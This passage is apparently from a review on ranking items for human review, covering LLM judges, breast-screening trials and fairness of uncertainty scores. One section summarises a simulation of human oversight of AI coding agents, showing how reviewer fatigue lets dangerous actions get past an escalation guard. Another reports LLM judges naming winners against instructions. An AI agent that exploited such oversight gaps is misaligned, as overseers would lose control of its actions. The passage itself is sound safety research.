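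It is less clear that the connections between items explain these gains. On X-IIoTID, the method did better without the information about neighbours, and on CICIDS2017 it did as well when Tao and Jiang shuffled that information. PairAudit also prioritised items that the detector had called harmless, which favours finding missed attacks, but on two datasets it still beat an uncertainty list with the same priority. Tao and Jiang chose the four tasks after the fact and assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, so gains elsewhere may well be smaller.

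Requests to language models seldom form a network, so the trial itself may be the most useful part for teams that work with these models. A team could use the same procedure to compare any two review lists. On these four tasks, the trial used only 5% to 7% of the review budget. On another dataset, the method rejected a bad change after 66 checks. Making that change without a trial would have reduced the errors found from 1,120 to 863. With the trial, the number fell only to 1,097.

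### Which verdicts to review first

Language models also judge pairs of responses, often against a list of criteria. A judge may find one response more accurate and the other clearer, and the criteria may not specify which matters more. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, studied how models handle such conflicts and whether the conflicts help reviewers choose which examples to check.

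The review comparison used no model, only human scores from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI responses on task performance, communication, interaction and trust. Each criterion scores +1 if the person preferred the first response, −1 if they preferred the second and 0 for a tie. A simple rule averages the four scores and picks a winner whenever the average isn't zero. The rule picked a winner in 26,710 cases. In 487 of these, the person had chosen the other response overall, and in another 1,548 the person had called the pair a tie.

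The usual review order starts with the averages closest to zero. But consider two pairs of responses:

$$(+1,0,0,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(+1,+1,-1,0)$$

Both average 0.25. In one, a single criterion favours the first response and nothing counts against it. In the other, the criteria conflict, and giving more weight to the third could erase the first response's lead. Pan and colleagues put every pair of the conflicting kind at the front of the list. There were 2,222 of these, or 8.32% of the verdicts. They compared this order with ranking by margin and with a logistic model trained on earlier HUMAINE data to predict errors. The table gives the share of errors that reviewers would see, with ties counted as errors only in the last column:

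| Order of review | 1% budget | 8.32% budget | 20% budget | 8.32% budget, ties count as errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1% | 8.3% | 20% | 8.3% |
| Smallest margin | 3.2% | 26.7% | 64.1% | 23.2% |
| Conflicting criteria first | 6.5% | 54.0% | 59.9% | 23.7% |
| Trained error model | 13.1% | 53.8% | 76.3% | 32.5% |

At the middle budget, reviewing conflicts first had a lift of 6.5 and found twice as many reversed verdicts as reviewing the smallest margins first. It needed no training data. The trained model found about the same number at that budget. It did much better than conflicts-first review at 1%, because it could rank the conflicts, and at 20%, because conflicts-first review had run out of conflicts and filled the rest of the budget with random items.

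Even the good lists had low precision. Only 263 of the 2,222 conflicts (12%) were reversed verdicts, because fewer than 2% of all verdicts were reversed. The advantage over ordering by smallest margin almost disappeared when choosing a winner in a tie counted as an error. People had called many of the pairs with only one criterion in favour a tie overall, and those pairs come early in a list ordered by margin. Before choosing a review order, a team therefore has to decide whether choosing a winner in a tie is a mistake worth finding.

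These results seem unlikely to carry over to verdicts by a model judge, because the conflict list depends on correct scores for each criterion. In MultiPref, Pan and colleagues replaced each annotator's scores with those of another annotator who had judged the same pair. On 2,175 pairs where both sets of scores gave a clear winner, the share of verdicts that contradicted the original annotator's overall choice rose from 0.6% to 29.9%. None of those pairs had a criterion that favored the losing response, so a conflict list would have missed all of these errors.

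Model judges can fail in the same way. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses on which four human annotators had agreed that the criteria conflicted, and showed each pair to the judges in both orders. They told the judges not to name a winner when the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, an OpenAI model, named a winner in 16 of 45 valid replies, and three smaller models did so in 54% to 86%. All four always followed the rule given their own scores. They named winners because they had scored the responses differently from the annotators, and those scores showed no conflict.

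Other judges broke the rule even when given the correct scores. Without written reasoning, six open models named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, although they made no mistakes when one response was better or equal on every criterion. With reasoning switched on, three models wrongly named a winner only twice in 9,720 judgments. A program can apply the rule without errors and with very little computation, so human reviewers would do better to check the scores on each criterion than the final verdict.

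When the instructions did not say how to weigh the criteria against each other, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of 400 replies about conflicting pairs. In 119 of those, it gave no reason for preferring one criterion over another. A reader who saw only the verdict could not tell that the criteria had not settled the question.

### Hard classes and the training budget

Reviewers can also use difficulty scores to rank whole classes instead of single answers. Large models that label photographs do far worse on some classes than on others, and CLIP, a much smaller model that matches pictures with descriptions, can help predict which ones with less compute. This requires at least 20 labelled pictures per class. On photographs of 40 human activities, the rank correlation between CLIP's accuracy on a class and the average accuracy of six large models was 0.82. Checking the 14 classes with the lowest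 CLIP accuracy would cover 12 of the 19 on which the large models were least accurate, about 1.8 times as many as a random choice of 14 would cover on average.

The same kind of ranking worked poorly for choosing training examples. In a simulation with three sets of classroom photographs, drawing up to 30% more training examples from the hard classes raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on one set, compared with uniform sampling, but lowered it by 0.6 points on another and by 11.3 points on the third. Weighting the classes more aggressively also did worse than uniform sampling on average, partly because it gave the largest share of examples to one class, people standing near a blackboard, which CLIP classified correctly only 3% of the time. The low accuracy showed that this class needed checking, but adding examples of it left fewer for the other classes.

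## Clinical trials and systems in use

Most of the tests so far compared review lists on past data, often with simulated reviewers. In daily use, a score also affects which cases people see, how long they spend on each one and how much they trust the machine. Breast cancer screening is a good place to study these effects because European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and they can use a score to decide which women need the second reading. Many of the cancers that screening misses are also diagnosed within a couple of years.

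### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. They excluded 19 women and analyzed the remaining 105,915. In the AI group, a system called Transpara rated each examination from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, which were 7.2% of the total. Radiologists in either group could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two of them decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to determine which group's examinations they would read.

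The main results come from two analyses of the same women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years.

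| Outcome | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI | Analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 2025 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 | 2025 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 | 2025 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 2025 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2026 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% | 2026 |
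| Specificity (share of women without cancer not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 2026 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' judgment, reports a similar reduction of 44.3% in an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women. Nearly all of the reduction came from second readings, since the number of consensus meetings hardly changed.

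The interval cancer result shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening in the control group, which is what the researchers designed the trial to test. They had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than the control group's. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

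The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger, though the figure needs interpretation. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

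### What the trial says about routing

Transpara's score estimated the risk of cancer, not the chance that the software or a radiologist would be wrong. It is still a sensible way to choose which examinations get a second radiologist, because a radiologist can only miss a cancer that is there. Suppose one examination has a 5% risk of cancer and another has a 0.1% risk, and a radiologist misses one cancer in four. The chance of a missed cancer is 1.25% for the first examination and 0.025% for the second, so a second reading of the first is 50 times as likely to be useful. The score does not help with cancers that the software rates low, since only one radiologist sees them.

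This reasoning works because cancer is rare and missing a case is the error that matters most. It doesn't support using a risk score when the two kinds of error matter equally, or using a difficulty score that nobody has tested in a clinic.

The trial also changed the information radiologists received, as well as the number of readers. For examinations rated 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after a first look. Hernström and colleagues deliberately let them see the rating from the start, hoping that they would miss fewer cancers in high-rated examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-rated ones. For the top 1% of ratings, radiologists were instructed to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

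Compared with the control group, routing only removed second readings, which can hardly explain why radiologists found more cancers. The gain probably came from the marks and the visible ratings, though some radiologists may also have taken more care when they knew nobody else would read the examination. The Korean study AI-STREAM fits this explanation. According to the meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist read each examination in that study, and detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. The number of readers was the same with and without AI, so routing played no part.

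MASAI is therefore good evidence that the system as a whole works, but the marks may have made up for cancers missed because of routing. A third group, in which the rating determined only the number of readers, would have shown whether this happened. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Of its 16 radiologists, 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, so less experienced radiologists might do worse when reading alone.

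### The German PRAIM study

The PRAIM study used AI to redirect radiologists' attention, with two radiologists still reading every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used the AI viewer saw a "normal" tag on examinations the software classified as clearly healthy, which were 56.7% of the total. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these examinations to be clear, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it.

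The safety net resembles the way annotation teams recheck labels that differ from a model's prediction. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them. They called back 541 of these women and diagnosed cancer in 204. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 0.6% of all examinations in the AI group. Cancers that a radiologist has missed are rarer still, so rechecking after an alert probably found cancer at well over 14 times the rate of rechecking clear verdicts at random.

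Eisemann and colleagues say screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. The true number may be lower, because the other radiologist might have spotted some of them. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

The comparison between groups is weaker than MASAI's because it was not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a tool for enlarging all four images at once. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

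Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether they had the tag. This correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
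| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Women called back, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Women called back, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The correction more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a 16% rise in callbacks into a slight fall. Several other corrections for the bias gave similar results. Eisemann and colleagues also tested their method on a placebo comparison, where there should have been no difference. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test can't rule out a remaining bias about two-thirds as large as the reported gain. The safety net provides some separate support, since its 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the corrected gain of 1.0. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, the company that makes the AI system.

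Other programmes have reported similar changes. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, AI-assisted reading was accompanied by a rise in detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and a 33.5% fall in reading workload. Better evidence may come from a trial in England that began in November 2026 and is set to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

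### Letting the AI decide only when it is confident

A Dutch study that Sarah Verboom and colleagues published in 2025, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation*, tested an uncertainty score directly. Their AI model gave each mammogram a probability of cancer and a measure of uncertainty. If the model was certain, its decision to clear or recall the patient was final. Two radiologists read the rest of the mammograms. The best uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's average probability for the most suspicious part of the image.

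Verboom and colleagues applied this rule to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht, using half to choose the cut-offs and the other half to test them. The model's predictions were certain for 38% of the examinations. If the model had decided those, screening would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 when radiologists read everything, and the callback rate would have been almost the same.

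The rule divides examinations very differently from MASAI's. Cancer was about equally common where the model was certain (9.8 per 1,000) and where it was uncertain (8.6), because the certain examinations included obvious tumours as well as obviously healthy breasts. But the model was more accurate on the certain examinations (AUROC 0.96) than on the uncertain ones (0.87). The score therefore sent radiologists the examinations on which the model was less reliable, as a difficulty score should.

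On examinations where the model was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. The test half contained fewer than 80 cancers among these examinations, so the gap is about three cancers and could be due to chance. About 19% of callbacks would have happened without any radiologist seeing the images. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review those examinations too, which would add only four or five per 1,000.

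Routing by risk can save more readings when tested on past data. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which this routing could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That study used three-dimensional images, so the two savings are not directly comparable.

Studies of past examinations also don't measure any change in the radiologists' behavior. The Dutch radiologists read an ordinary mix of cases, and they might do better or worse if every examination on their list were difficult for the AI.

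### Looking for cancers after a clear result

The ScreenTrustMRI trial, also in Sweden, used a score to decide which women should get magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) after a clear mammogram. MRI finds more tumours than mammography but costs too much to offer to everyone. Software called AISmartDensity estimated each woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, describes the selected women as having a raised risk that the mammogram had missed a cancer. After a clear mammogram, the risk of cancer is close to the chance that the result is wrong, although it also includes tumours that start growing later.

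*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,315 women with high scores to have an MRI scan or not. Over 27 months, they counted interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. They found 4.8 such cases per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 without it.

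This is strong evidence that the extra scan helps women with high scores. But all the women in the comparison had high scores, so it doesn't show how much better the score is than other ways of choosing whom to scan. An older trial, DENSE, allows a rough comparison because it selected women by breast density. MRI prevented 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and 4.1 per 1,000 in DENSE. The score may well be the better way to choose, but the trials took place in different populations.

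The review in this trial was an additional scan by MRI, which can reveal a tumour that no radiologist could see on the mammogram. A second radiologist looking at the same images would have corrected fewer of these errors. MRI raises review value by making a check more likely to correct a mistake, so the trial supports spending a limited budget on better evidence as well as on more readers.

### How much time is saved

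Reading mammograms is only part of a radiologist's job, so a 44% cut in readings reduces their total work by less than 44%. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated the effect of replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway's screening programme. Reading took 6.5 person-years in 2024, or 9% of the work of radiologists at the country's breast centres. Halving it would save about 3.3 person-years, or 4.5% of their work.

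Hovda and colleagues allowed one minute for each reading, although the measured average was 41 seconds, so the real saving may be smaller. They allowed an hour of a radiologist's time for every woman called back. If AI raised the callback rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved. By their figures, the time added would equal the time saved at a callback rate of about 4.9%.

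By this calculation, AI would have saved time overall in MASAI. The AI group had 48,444 fewer readings than the control group, which would save about 800 hours at a minute each, while the 83 additional callbacks would take about 83 hours.

The readings that AI removes are also likely to be the quick ones. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. Leaving the tagged examinations unread would have removed 59% of the readings but only about 46% of the reading time. It would also have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found in that group. A good score should set aside the easy items, so counting those items will overestimate the time saved.

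### Trust in the machine's verdict

Reviewers can defer too readily to a machine, a tendency called automation bias. Sánchez describes experiments in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, a model's wrong advice misled even doctors who had received training in AI. There are also signs of a longer-term effect. In one colonoscopy study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from small or non-randomized studies, which don't show how large or lasting the effects are.

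Radiologists in the screening studies didn't accept every alarm. In MASAI, they called back only 38.9% of the women with the top 1% of ratings, despite the instruction to call them back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In PRAIM, radiologists saw the alert only after reaching a verdict, and they rejected 52% of the alerts. Asking for a human verdict first is a sensible safeguard because it gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the machine's output.

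Too much trust in a "normal" tag is harder to detect, because nobody notices the missed cancer at the time. In PRAIM, among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the control group. This could mean that the tag made them less careful, but they also called back a slightly larger share of these women in the AI group (1.2%, compared with 1.1%), which one would not expect from less careful readers. The comparison includes only 45 cancers, and the groups were not randomized, so it doesn't settle the question.

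Removing easy cases could also affect reviewers by making cancer more common among the cases they read. In PRAIM's AI group, the examinations without a "normal" tag had 15.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.4 in the whole group. Radiologists who read only those examinations would see cancer more than twice as often. That might keep them alert, and MASAI's designers expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew that cancer was more common. But the radiologists would also have fewer quick cases between the slow ones, and might start to see problems in healthy breasts. Mixing in some easy cases would reduce the risk of these false alarms and give the team a sample of the cases that the score removes.

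### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Most of the calculations so far assume that the reviewer is as accurate on the last item as on the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption for people who supervise AI coding agents. These agents can delete files or release software, so an automated guard scores each proposed action for risk and sends any that score above a cut-off to a person for approval.

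Turan built a set of 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult to judge, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked. To see how far opinions differ, Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who follows rules strictly. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. These results show that the labels depend heavily on a reviewer's attitude to risk, but they don't measure how often people would disagree.

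The tired reviewer is also simulated. The chance of catching a dangerous action after $\ell$ reviews is

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\ 1-0.02\cdot\max(0,\ \ell-C)\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews that the person can do before getting tired. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan then varied the guard's cut-off and counted the dangerous actions that got past both the guard and the reviewer:

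| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard escalates everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety is highest at a middle rate of escalation. If the guard escalates too little, dangerous actions go ahead without review, and if it escalates too much, the reviewer is already tired when some of the dangerous actions arrive.

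Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so it is not evidence about real people. The percentages are even less likely to apply elsewhere. Two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous, but most actions by an agent in real use would be routine, so the best escalation rate would probably be much lower. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break and never makes a mistake when fresh.

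The order of review matters too. If the reviewer could check the riskiest actions first, escalating more would only add items to the end of the list. The earlier reviews would be just as accurate, and even a tired reviewer would catch 20% of the dangerous actions that remained. Under Turan's formula, escalating more could then never make the system less safe, although the extra reviews might not be worth the reviewer's time. The middle peak is therefore mainly a problem for live decisions, which reviewers have to make as requests arrive. A team cleaning a dataset can sort the whole list and stop when its reviewers get tired.

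Fatigue also changes which items are worth reviewing. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, a perfect reviewer's work is worth the cost when an item has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. For a tired reviewer who catches only 20% of errors, that cut-off rises to 25%, even if the reviewer never overturns a correct answer. If the cut-off is fixed, a tired reviewer will receive many items that are no longer worth checking.

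Turan proposes a study with human reviewers to measure how quickly their accuracy falls. Screening programmes may already have much of the necessary data. Norway's database has reading times from 15 of the country's 16 breast centres. Linking the order of those readings to later interval cancers could show whether radiologists miss more cancers towards the end of a session.

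## Audits of what the scores miss and whom they disadvantage

Reviewers can correct only the errors that reach the review list. A difficulty score can disadvantage a small group in two ways. If the training data contain few examples like them, the model may be unsure about most members of the group. The score then flags them too often, which takes up reviewers' time and delays the group's cases. The model may instead apply a pattern that holds for everyone else and be confidently wrong. Those errors get low scores, so nobody checks them.

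### Groups that the score flags too often

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines two hypothetical cases under UK law, one on consumer credit and one on the risk of reoffending. In the credit case, applicants from groups that lenders have long underserved often have incomplete credit histories, so a model is less certain about them. A cut-off on entropy then sends more of them to manual review, where they wait longer and the result depends more on the individual loan officer. The paper argues that this can be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone.

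They also doubt that the extra review helps in these cases. No one yet knows whether a borrower will default, and a loan officer working without the model can't predict it any better. They would rather show the officer the model's prediction with a warning that it is uncertain. That is easier to defend legally, but they say it is unclear whether it would lead to better decisions.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also says that withholding low-confidence predictions falls unequally on small subgroups. It proposes withholding a prediction only when the data give enough evidence to reject both possible answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) says that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it doesn't want to serve.

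### Confident errors in small groups

The opposite failure is harder to notice because average accuracy can improve while it happens. Selective classification lets a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold, much as in the Dutch mammography study. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets with known shortcuts, which are features that usually accompany a label in the training data but aren't what the label means.

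One dataset contains chest X-rays of patients with and without pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. The model then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. In the other datasets, the shortcuts were gender for predicting hair colour, the background for predicting the kind of bird, negation words for predicting whether one sentence follows from another, and mentions of Christianity for predicting whether a comment is toxic.

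Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models withheld more answers, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, the sentence dataset, withholding half of the answers raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, which widened the gap between them from 12 points to 20. The worst group's accuracy fell on the hair-colour photographs, and on the other three datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

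Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. For a task with two labels, they define confidence as

$$\hat c(x)=\tfrac12\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability of the predicted label. A threshold of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and the model withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. If most of a group's margins are well above zero, this removes a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. If most are below zero, it does the reverse.

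The table shows an invented example with two groups whose margins follow normal curves of equal width:

| | Large group (95% of items) | Small group (5%) | All items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy when the model answers everything | 90% | 40% | 88% |
| Answers withheld and sent to people | 38% | 67% | 39% |
| Accuracy of the answers that the model gives | 98% | 32% | 96% |
| Share of errors that reach a reviewer | 89% | 62% | 82% |

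People review two-thirds of the small group's items, but the answers they don't check are wrong more often than the group's answers were before review. Reviewing the same number of the group's items at random would find slightly more of its errors. The overall figures look excellent even though this group, with 5% of the items, now has about half of the remaining errors.

Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions including the normal, withholding answers always raises accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and always lowers it for one that starts below. A group above 50% can still fall further behind other groups. To measure this, they compared each model with a reference that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the model but spread them over the groups at random. The models did substantially worse than the reference on the worst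 group.

The best remedy they found was to reduce the accuracy gap between groups before withholding any answers. They did this with group distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Withholding answers then improved accuracy for the worst group too, at close to the rate of the reference. But this training requires a group label for every example, which many teams don't have.

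### What compression does to rare groups

Developers often compress a model to reduce the computation needed to run it, for example by pruning (removing) most of its weights. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, found that compressed models had nearly the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved very differently on a small subset of images. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, then asked which people were in that subset. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men, while 14% showed other blond people.

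Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the errors changed unevenly:

| Error rate | Men, before | Men, after | Others, before | Others, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-blond people classified as blond | 0.9% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond people classified as non-blond | 62.7% | 67.9% | 19.1% | 26.8% |
| All errors | 2.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 8.9% |

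Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the rate rose by 50% for men and 6% for others. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the men's rate started very low and rose by only half a percentage point. In the second row, the rate rose more for others, and total errors grew by about a quarter in both groups. The more serious problem for blond men is that the full-sized networks misclassified 63% of them even before compression.

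Hooker and colleagues also found a way to identify difficult images without group labels, which is more useful to reviewers. They trained 30 compressed and 30 uncompressed networks and ranked the images by how much the two sets of predictions differed. Networks with 90% of their weights pruned were wrong on 38% of the images in the top tenth and 6% of all images. Checking that tenth would find about 63% of the errors, a lift of 6.3 over checking a random tenth. Images of under-represented kinds were also more common near the top.

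Still, the ranking can only find images on which compression changes the answer. If the full-sized and compressed networks all classify a blond man as non-blond, his photograph goes to the bottom of the list.

### Shortcuts make wrong answers look easy

Shortcuts also distort the scores that teams use to find wrong labels. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background matches the kind of bird in 95% of the training images. Suppose a photograph shows a waterbird on land. For a network that relies on backgrounds, the example is easy if it is wrongly labeled "landbird", because that label matches the background, and hard if it is correctly labeled "waterbird". A reviewer who follows the score would check the correct label and skip the wrong one.

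Fazla and Hashemi explain why this affects so many scores. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a background is usually simpler than a bird. Let $\beta_s$ be the strength of the shortcut, $\beta_c$ the strength of the feature that really determines the label, and $\alpha$ the share of examples that fit the shortcut. For an idealised network, they prove that the shortcut dominates early training if

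$$\beta_s(2\alpha-1)>\beta_c$$

The shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the real feature when 95% of examples fit it, but five times as strong when 60% do. During this early period, the expected loss is below $\log 2$, the loss from giving both classes equal probability, for examples that fit the shortcut and above it for those that don't, however hard the bird itself is to classify. Average loss, the area under the margin, the error norm and the gradient norm all depend on the loss during training, so the shortcut affects all of them.

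*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well per-example scores pick out examples that break a spurious correlation, using ten datasets. On Waterbirds, ranking by forgetting events found these examples with an average precision of 24%, compared with 5% for a random order. The error norm and uncertainty scores also clearly beat chance on all five datasets in the main comparison. Scores based on an image's distance from similar images did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets, so they are less likely to separate examples that follow the correlation from those that break it.

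A list full of examples that break the model's shortcut can be very useful to a reviewer checking the model's outputs, since the model is often wrong about them. But a reviewer who uses the same list to check labels will waste time on correct labels and miss the wrong ones that fit the shortcut.

Fazla and Hashemi try to separate the two kinds of difficulty. They first train a network to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight, after each epoch, to the examples it already finds easy. They then freeze that network, $f_s$, and train a second one, $f_c$, with the loss

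$$\ell\big(y_i,\ f_c(x_i)+\log f_s(x_i)\big)$$

The added term already accounts for whatever the background predicts, so the second network has to learn about the bird to reduce the loss further. Each image gets two scores, one for each network's average loss. For the 100 images with the hardest birds by the second score, those scores were very similar to the ones from a network trained on images of the birds alone (cosine similarity 0.92, where 1 is the maximum).

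An ordinary network trained on just 10% of the training data, chosen using the scores, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.9% on Waterbirds and 84.3% on a set of car photographs. Training on all the data gave 81.2% and 66.0%. These tests show that the scores are good for choosing training data, which is a different task from finding wrong labels. The second score should be high for the waterbird labelled "landbird", but it would also be high for a correctly labelled bird of an unusual species.

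### Ranking within each class

Some classes are harder than others, and a single list can fill up with the hardest ones. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the variance of gradients for the class of each image:

$$z_i=\frac{\mathrm{VoG}_i-\text{mean of its class}}{\text{standard deviation of its class}}$$

Standardizing scores within each class prevents a class from dominating the review list merely because its images tend to have cluttered backgrounds. If photographs of bottles have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a bottle that scores 12 is one standard deviation above its class average. If apples average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, an apple that scores 6 is two standard deviations above, so the reviewer sees the apple first.

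Comparing each example only with others in its class doesn't help groups within a class. When Agarwal and colleagues computed the score from the first three epochs, the apples ranked easiest were disproportionately red. A green apple is still compared with all the other apples, most of which may be red, so the adjustment doesn't remove its disadvantage. Dharmasiri and colleagues found the same limitation on a larger scale. Although they drew equally from every class, in one set of car photographs the easiest tenth still fit the shortcut almost perfectly, and the hardest tenth contained far more exceptions to it than a random tenth.

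Ranking within classes can also hide differences in their error rates. Suppose two classes have 1,000 items each, with 100 wrong labels in one and 10 in the other. If reviewers check the top 50 in each class, they can find at most 60 of the 110 errors, even with a perfect score. They could find 100 errors with the same 100 reviews if at least 90 of those reviews went to the first class.

### Errors that annotators repeat

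A shortcut at least leaves some correctly labelled exceptions that contradict it. A mistake that annotators repeat nearly everywhere becomes the model's rule, as with the cats labelled "dog". Imagine 1,000 photographs of coyotes, 900 of which annotators have labelled "dog". A model that reproduces those proportions gives each photograph a 90% probability of "dog":

$$\text{loss for the wrong label}=-\log 0.9\approx0.11\qquad\text{loss for the right label}=-\log 0.1\approx2.30$$

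The score flags the 100 correct "coyote" labels and misses the 900 wrong "dog" labels. A reviewer who accepts the model's suggestions would change "coyote" to "dog" and make the dataset worse. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* warns that automatic label correction can add errors in the same way.

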